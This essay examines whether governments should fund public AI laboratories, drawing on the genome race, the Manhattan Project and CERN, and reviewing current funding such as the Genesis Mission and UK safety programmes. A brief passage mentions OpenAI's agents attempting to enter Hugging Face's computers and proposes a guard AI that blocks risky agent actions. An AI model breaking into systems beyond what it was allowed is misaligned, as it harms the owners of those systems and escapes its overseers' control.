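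Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured how those two years affected later research. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes first read in the same year. Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also checked what happened to research on a gene once it became free. She concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. She did not judge whether Celera did harm overall, since it may have caused the whole genome to be read sooner.

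Public money therefore bought an alternative to a private monopoly, which is part of what Hibbard wanted, even though the public programme had no decisive lead. A free public AI model nearly as good as the private ones would limit what the owners of private models could charge and weaken their hold on the public. It would not make the private models safer, and outlaws could download it.

The race also made the public project less careful. Two laboratory heads had urged Collins to accept 99.9% accuracy instead of 99.99%, which in a sequence of three billion letters means 3 million errors instead of 300,000. The draft had roughly the lower accuracy. The scientists corrected it over the next three years, and no one was hurt, because a wrong letter in a database does nothing by itself. A public AI laboratory that released a machine early, planning to fix its goals later, might be unable to do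 so.

### The bomb and the collider

People who want governments to build advanced AI usually cite the Manhattan Project or CERN. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion at 1940s prices and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. It shows that a government can take the lead in a new technology if it spends enough. But it had no commercial competitors, and in wartime the government could direct factories and scientists in ways it could not today. The project began as a race against Germany. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb, yet Joseph Rotblat is the only project scientist known to have left for that reason. The American lead lasted only four years after the war, partly because spies had passed the design to the Soviet Union.

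Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Its members pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, and thousands of visiting scientists share machines that no single university could afford. These features are attractive for an AI laboratory, but CERN has never had a commercial competitor, because discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be sold. It therefore lost nothing by taking about 14 years from approving its largest collider to switching it on. An AI laboratory that took that long to build its machines could fall behind private companies.

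### Two billion dollars a day

Celera planned to spend $300 million over three years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now spend that much on buildings and equipment in under four hours. In January 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their plans for the year at $640 billion or more. By the end of October, those plans had risen to $720–740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and sites for servers.

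The table converts the funding for some public programmes to the same scale, at $1.34 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. Some sums are annual budgets and others cover several years, so the last column is only a guide to size.

| Programme | Money | What it does | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "gigafactories" | €20 billion planned, partly private | Supplies computing | More than 11 days |
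| Genesis Mission, US | Over $5 billion from agencies | Applies AI to science | 2½ days |
| National AI Research Resource, US | $2.6 billion over six years, as proposed in 2023 | Supplies computing | 31 hours |
| AI Security Institute, UK | £66 million a year | Tests models, studies safety | 1 hour |
| Safeguarded AI, UK | £59 million | Studies safety | 1 hour |
| Alignment Project, UK and partners | £27 million | Studies safety | 26 minutes |
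| US government testing centre | $10 million a year | Tests models | 7 minutes |
| Apertus, Switzerland | About $10 million of computing (estimate) | Builds an open model, behind the frontier | 7 minutes |

The comparison exaggerates the gap because the four companies use most of their chips to serve customers and rent many of them out. A government would not need $730 billion to build one frontier model. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development is a better measure of what a public rival would need each year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that this was about $5 billion in 2024, and it has surely risen since. Even $5 billion is as much as all the agencies in the Genesis Mission have committed.

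Private spending on AI may not last, either. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their businesses brought in. If investors lose patience, the public share of AI spending could rise without governments spending more, though governments usually cut back in a slump too.

### What the programmes do

None of the programmes in the table builds a frontier system. The Genesis Mission comes closest in ambition. President Trump set it up under the Department of Energy in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery, and its founders compared it to the Manhattan Project. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that companies have promised it $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, which makes the government more a customer of the frontier developers than a competitor. Both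 chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered the mission about $468 million. The mission's director, Darío Gil, says it is "limited by funding".

Genesis Mission money goes to science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists the 12 latest large projects, which cover fusion reactors, underground heat, rare-earth metals, crops and particle accelerators, but not how to keep AI under control.

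The National AI Research Resource lends computing to American academics who cannot afford their own. It has run as a pilot since January 2024, with equipment and services from government agencies and companies. The EU has a similar programme on a larger scale. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites, which it calls AI factories, where researchers and start-ups can train models on public supercomputers, and it plans several gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These programmes help more people understand the technology, but they don't favour safe projects over unsafe ones unless safety is a condition of access.

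Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, along with its data and training methods. Its larger version has 70 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment, so the total was about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold. MIRI's draft treaty, which sets a limit of 10²⁴, would have forbidden this training.

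Britain spends more on safety itself. Its AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the institute is the best-funded agency of its kind. Its American counterpart gets about a ninth as much, although most frontier developers work in the United States. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the funding as part of a package that also aims to expand British AI firms.

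The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives outside researchers up to £1 million each to study how to make AI act as its designers intend. Its first round funded more than 60 projects, according to the institute. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million in funding (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are best pursued outside the leading laboratories. That is a good reason to fund such research, but researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise a company that helped pay for their work.

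Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, takes a more speculative approach. Its researchers want to build a mathematical description of part of the world, such as a power grid, and have an AI system propose actions together with a proof that they stay within agreed limits. A simpler program would then check the proof. An inspector would not have to know the machine's goals, which would avoid the hardest problem with Hibbard's licences. But a proof about a power grid is only as reliable as the description of the grid, and nobody has such a description of a whole society.

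### Proposals to go further

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", a European-led laboratory to build advanced, trustworthy systems. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The upper figure is about $40 billion, a little over half of what Amazon alone spent on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. That budget could pay for serious research and large models, but it is unlikely to be enough to lead the field.

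A more radical design would remove the competition. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member countries banning everyone else from doing so. This extends Hibbard's idea of a government monopoly to many countries. Its great advantage is that, with no lawful rival, the consortium would not have to outspend anybody and could take as long over its work as CERN does. But governments would first have to shut down the frontier AI work of some of the world's richest companies, so the proposal requires a laboratory in addition to nearly everything that a ban on superintelligence requires.

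Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors and more than a dozen researchers. He wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guard on other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and block it if the chance was above a set limit. Such a guard might have stopped OpenAI's agents when they first tried to enter Hugging Face's computers.

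A government could back a laboratory that develops guard systems without competing to build the most powerful AI, because a guard only has to judge a powerful agent's actions, not match all its abilities. Researchers don't yet know whether a weaker system can do this reliably. Companies would also have to install the guard and accept the delays it causes, and a law may be the only way to make them all do so.

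### Objections and replies

Many people who fear advanced AI think a state project would speed up the race, but that depends on what the money buys. Competition from Celera made the public genome project work faster, and competition from a public project could do the same to a company. A well-funded American project would also frighten China, whatever its stated purpose. Testing a rival's model, however, gives the rival no reason to hurry. The effect of safety research is less clear. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published a way to train machines from human judgements of their behaviour. It made models better at doing what people asked, which helped make ChatGPT a product that millions wanted.

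A state project could also give too few people too much power. Hibbard expected governments to use intelligent machines for political and military ends, and the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, also maintains America's nuclear weapons. In 2024 researchers at Forethought, a British non-profit, opposed on balance merging the American companies into one project. They argued that a merger would have uncertain effects on the race but would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Supporters of an international project answer that several governments would watch each other, and that CERN's rules against secrecy and military work have held for 70 years. But those rules were easy to keep because particle physics had little military value when CERN adopted them, and governments sharing a superintelligence would have much more reason to cheat.

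Public programmes also have to compete with private pay. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is more than the AI Security Institute's yearly budget. The institute was then advertising research posts at up to about £145,000. It has still hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some researchers will accept less money to work for the public. The Human Genome Project also attracted excellent scientists, although critics had predicted that it would bore them. But a public programme can lose its best people through caution as well as low pay. Venter had been an NIH scientist, and the NIH turned down his institute's request to fund the fast method that he later took to Celera.

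The last objection is that rivals abroad are outside the rules. Genome scientists solved this by inviting foreign laboratories to join, and laboratories in six countries, including China, contributed. Countries already share some work on AI safety. For example, Canadian and Australian government bodies help fund the Alignment Project. But a grant made in London puts no obligation on developers in Shenzhen or San Francisco. Hibbard's plan relies on treaties to bind developers abroad, and research funding cannot replace them.

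### What happened to the safer competitors

Private donors and investors have already tried something like Hibbard's strategy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all began with the idea that somebody careful should be at the frontier, and their record is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether having careful developers there slows a race.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. It has not done so for any project. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, complained on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

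Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. One company's restraint delayed the boom by a few months at most. Google responded to ChatGPT by rushing out its own chatbot and merging its two AI laboratories.

These companies have also done things that a less worried competitor might not have. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google published similar policies within a year, which suggests that a careful company at the frontier can set a standard that others copy. But the companies raised the standard when doing so required little sacrifice, and OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to lower the standard if a competitor took less care.

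Safe Superintelligence has kept furthest from the market. It said it would release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. Even so, Meta hired away its chief executive that summer, and Safe Superintelligence's investors will presumably want a return eventually.

On balance, the strategy seems to have sped up the race. It added well-funded competitors, and none of them dropped out when another company was ahead. This is uncertain, because Google or a Chinese company might have produced the same boom a year or two later. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking the whole industry and governments to slow down together, which suggests that Anthropic could not slow the race by example.

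Unlike these companies, a public laboratory would not have to sell anything to pay for its chips, but it would still need money from politicians every year. Lambright thinks political support for the Human Genome Project might have worn away if the project had not produced a draft genome alongside Celera's. A minister who has spent billions on a safe AI laboratory will want something to announce, and it is hard to announce that the laboratory has decided not to release its system.

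### What the present money is enough for

A large government could afford to train one very big model. Enough H100 chips to reach California's threshold in 100 days would have cost between $700 million and $1.1 billion at 2025 prices, roughly twice the Genesis Mission's funding in the Senate draft. Staying at the frontier would take much more money, because leading developers train new models every few months and use most of their research computing on experiments the public never sees. No programme in the table has the money for that, and one that did would be joining a race that the safer companies have so far failed to slow.

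Governments can easily afford testing. Britain built a respected institute for what the four companies spend in an hour, and the United States could match it for less than a fifth of the Senate's Genesis figure. But testers lack authority. They could not stop the release of OpenAI's Astra, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

Safety research could use more money than it gets. One day of the four companies' spending would pay for more than 50 funds the size of the Alignment Project, though there may not yet be enough trained researchers to use that much well. Giving universities computing and building models such as Apertus would help to train them. It would also give governments engineers who have built a large model themselves and do not depend on a developer's word about how it works. Hibbard's inspectors could be recruited from these engineers, and training them is the part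 of his proposed public funding that existing budgets can already cover.
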